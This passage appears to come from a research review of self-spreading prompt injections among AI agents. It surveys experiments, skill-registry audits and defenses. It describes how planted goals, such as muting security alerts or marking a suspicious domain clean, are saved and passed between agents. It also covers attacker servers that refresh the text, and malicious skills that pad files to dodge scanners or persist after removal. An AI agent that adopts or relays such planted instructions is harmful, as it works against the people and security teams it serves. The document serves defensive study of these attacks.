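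These values of R are rough because each comes from only 19 to 30 agents. Without a single Kimi agent that affected 19 others, Kimi's R would have been about 1.4. R also depends on the number of contacts between agents, which the researchers chose. They designed the larger simulations so that several separate files could reach every agent and the spread would not die out trivially. An office whose employees share fewer files would have a lower R with the same model.

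Assistants usually adopted the planted goal after reading a file that contained it. Those running GPT-5.6 Luna did so 69% of the time, and those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so every time. The models differed more in how often they passed the goal on. Affected assistants running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated it in about 85% of the new files they wrote, about twice the rate for the other two models.

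Across the larger runs, the most prolific 20% of affected agents caused 69% of the transfers, while 53% passed the content to no one. The three most prolific agents were each the most widely read in their run. One file directly affected 14 agents over 41 time steps. Checking the most widely read files first should therefore stop more transfers than checking the same number of files at random. This would help less with GPT-5.6 Luna, where no agent affected more than three others.

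Wiping an assistant's memory did not remove the files it had already written, and those files could affect it again. In one run, content from a poisoned file stopped spreading for 23 steps, then began spreading again because files containing it were still in circulation.

### What the attack needed

The main attack assumed that assistants could send files to any server on the internet. Whenever an affected assistant wrote a file, it sent the file to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text and returned the file, so the text did not degrade as assistants reworded it. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software used in the experiment, allows such connections by default, but a company can restrict them to a list of approved servers.

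The researchers also tested an attack without the server, using a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This attack affected 21% of assistants, reaching a second assistant in 30% of runs and a third in 12%. The researchers counted only assistants that kept both the goal and the instructions for spreading it. By that stricter count, the main attack affected between 32% and 73% of assistants. The missing server cannot account for the whole drop, because the models differed and the researchers spent less effort tuning the second attack.

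Without the server, the content mostly died out because assistants left it out of what they wrote. The first affected assistants omitted it from 32% of their files, and later ones from about 65%. Blocking unfamiliar servers would therefore considerably weaken such an attack but not stop it.

Another test came closer to poisoned threat intelligence by planting goals such as reporting a suspicious domain as clean and muting alerts about a certain account. With the server available, these goals affected 27% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 91% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both somewhat lower than in the main test.

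Finding a working attack cost $1.71 in calls to the target model for GPT-OSS-120B and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna, excluding the cost of the AI that ran the search. The more resistant model thus raised the attacker's costs about a hundredfold, but $199 would not deter a serious attacker. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after spending $59, when the attack was reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of runs. They did not test the strongest available models.

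### Agents that persuade one another

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because one agent persuades another to adopt them. In their first setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them began with an idea to promote. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted a passion for whale conservation but rejected the idea that AI should dominate humans, while Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted both. Far fewer agents adopted an idea when the first agent could message only one of the others.

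In the second setting, agents met in pairs, and between meetings they lost everything except their saved files. If one meeting spreads the idea with probability *p*, the idea keeps spreading when each affected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which is the same threshold as an R of 1. Agents that had saved the idea in the file containing their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two contacts each would be enough. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in 17% of meetings, so they would need about six contacts each.

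Some ideas changed as they spread. A message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the agents' own operating system and processor type. The new message spread just as well, but it no longer served the original purpose. The most stable content included an instruction for each agent to copy the text exactly.

Susceptibility depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the content even when the researchers put it in the model's standing instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task spread the content less than idle ones, often because they focused on the task and forgot the message.

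*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct attack on OpenClaw. An attempt counted as successful only if the target saved the planted instructions, carried out the attacker's command after a restart and passed the instructions on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through a malicious skill succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

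Zhang and colleagues multiplied Minimax-M2.5's 84% by an assumed five contacts to get a reproduction number of 4.2. This figure is not comparable with the 1.3 to 2.1 in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, because it covers only one round of contacts, while the other range covers all the agents that an affected agent went on to affect. The test channels were also quieter than real ones. In a busy group chat, other messages would compete with the attack, and a person might notice it.

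### Evidence from real agent networks

There is no good evidence yet that corrupted content has kept spreading from agent to agent outside experiments. The best place to look is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report of 506 posts there within 72 hours that contained instructions aimed at AI readers. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for ideas that spread between agents and found several attempts to create them, but none was very successful. They also built a local imitation of Moltbook, where their usual method of developing such ideas failed. Agents distrusted posts more than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the content.

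The evidence of malicious skills is much stronger. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, reports that the company Koi Security audited ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. *ClawdPwned* examined a similar number of OpenClaw skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined two larger registries that index skills for several coding agents.

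| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, reported by Underhill | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The shares differ so much partly because the audits used different definitions. Liu and colleagues first searched for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287 skills. They then ran those skills in isolation with fake passwords as bait, and manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. Their count is probably too low, because they never ran the other 94,093 skills. At the other extreme, *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) cites reports that up to 47% of ClawHub skills are malicious or have security problems, a category that also includes honest mistakes.

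Most malicious skills came from a few sources. One campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 that Koi found, and one attacker published 54.1% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes most of its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. The share of malicious skills therefore mostly reflects how many copies a few attackers uploaded. It is also a poor measure of the damage, which depends on how many people installed them.

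These skills mostly spread by broadcast, so a registry can remove them just as a feed operator can remove bad entries. The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. *MalSkillBench* also describes a skill designed to spread itself to other agents, but the design alone is not evidence that it spread.

Removing a malicious skill does not always end the harm. According to Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, some early ClawHub skills set up scheduled tasks that kept the attacker's connection open after the skill was removed. Unit 42 also found five malicious skills still available between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had introduced automatic scanning. ClawHub later deleted all five. One included a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to examine. Another fetched its financial recommendations from the publisher's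 website each time it ran, so the publisher could change them after installation.

### Monoculture collapse

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models all fail on the same input, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. In the paper's example, a bank's fraud detection system has five agents for different tasks, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a way of phrasing transactions that the model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because none of them disagrees.

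Monoculture can lead agents to make the same mistakes without communicating, whereas in what Reid and colleagues call conformity bias, agents talk one another into an error. A company can tell the two apart by testing each agent alone on the same cases and then letting them confer. Mistakes the agents share when working alone are due to monoculture, and mistakes that appear only after they confer are due to conformity. Reid and colleagues suggest including new types of fraud in the test and measuring how similar the answers are. They caution that agents can express the same idea in different words, which makes them look more varied than they are.

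The two failures can reinforce each other. If an attacker finds content that one agent adopts, every other agent on the same model is likely to adopt it too, which raises R. If half the agents instead use a model that never adopts the content, and agents of both kinds mix at random, half of an affected agent's contacts are immune and R falls by half. An R of 1.6 becomes 0.8 and the spread dies out, but an R of 2.1 becomes 1.05 and the spread can continue.

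Every simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a single model with an attack tuned for it, so its results describe networks in which every agent runs the same model. A network of different models might resist attacks better, but in the trials by Zhang and colleagues, the attack through skills succeeded 87% to 91% of the time on four of the five models, so mixing those four would have helped very little.

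### Which defenses carry over to agents

The simplest defense is a written warning in an agent's standing instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas gave nearly total immunity, even against content tuned to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded affected ones to delete the content. Zhang and colleagues had much less success with the strictest rules they found in public use, which cut the attack success rate from 65% to 37%. At that rate, an affected agent with five contacts would still spread the content to an average of 1.85 of them per round.

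The two studies used different attacks, models and warnings, so it is hard to say why the results differ. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues' attack wrote its instructions into the same file as the rules. The agents often gave both equal weight and followed whichever was more specific.

A provenance check can examine information before an agent saves it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that looked for planted instructions in agents' memories. It flagged all 104 affected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 memories with legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. When the researchers had it check whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only 4 of the 24 and still caught all the affected memories.

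The classifier inferred each note's origin from its wording, so an attacker who imitates the user well might get past it. A record of which document each note came from would be harder to fake. The classifier also caught only one of five memories that held a false belief without any instruction. A note falsely saying that a domain is harmless would be one example. It lacks the instructions that made the planted goals spread, but an agent might still repeat it in a report because it seems relevant.

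Limits on automatic action are less effective than they seem. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands OpenClaw could run, the attacker's commands never ran, but 75% of the agents still saved the planted instructions and 70% passed them on, almost as many as before. These agents appeared unaffected while they exposed others, including any that lacked the restriction.

Zhang and colleagues stopped the attack completely by running each agent's actions in a temporary container, so any change to its instruction files disappeared when the session ended. This presumably also discards changes that the owner wants to keep. OpenClaw already offered this isolation, but none of the 82 configuration files they examined on GitHub used it. People who publish their configurations may not be typical.

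Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, combined provenance with quarantine. They had shown that planted content could pass through three agents in a row, even when the agents ran on different software. Their defense has five rules:

1. The system labels outside material as untrusted, along with anything an agent writes after reading it.
2. Agents cannot change their own core instruction files.
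3. Notes enter long-term memory only in a fixed format, not as free text.
4. An agent cannot reread an untrusted file while it has permission for risky actions, such as running commands or messaging other agents.
5. An agent that has just read new outside material loses permission for risky actions.

In tests on one of the three agent systems the researchers studied, the defense blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They also proved that planted content cannot be saved, reread and then used to cause a risky action, provided the labeling misses nothing and the system enforces the rules on every file. They report that ordinary work continued but do not measure how often the rules interfered with it.

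The fifth rule would seriously hinder an AI defender. Changing a security policy counts as a risky action, so a defender that had just read an outside threat report could not block a domain on its own. A person could approve the block, or a simpler program could pass on only the domain and a label in a fixed format. The second option would still need a never-block list to catch reports that wrongly label safe domains as malicious.

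Quarantine is easier for skills, because an agent does not have to install one as soon as it appears. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a system that scores a skill's written instructions before use and sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The system is not designed to catch attacks hidden entirely in the accompanying code. No check before installation can catch advice that the publisher changes later, as the publisher of the financial skill could do.

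Expiry dates on agents' memories might help, because corrupted content otherwise persists there. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, affected assistants showed no measurable loss of the content over 15 time steps. In the larger runs, half of all transfers happened within ten steps of the agent adopting the content. Deleting outside notes after ten steps could therefore prevent at most about half of the transfers. At best, that would stop the spread only if R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the content, were below 2.

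Regularly cleaning affected agents has a similar limit, because a cleaned agent can adopt the content again. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if owners cleaned half of the affected agents after every round of contacts, between 37% and 58% of agents would still be affected at any time, depending on the model. The calculation assumes five contacts per round, and with only one, the same cleaning would end the spread.
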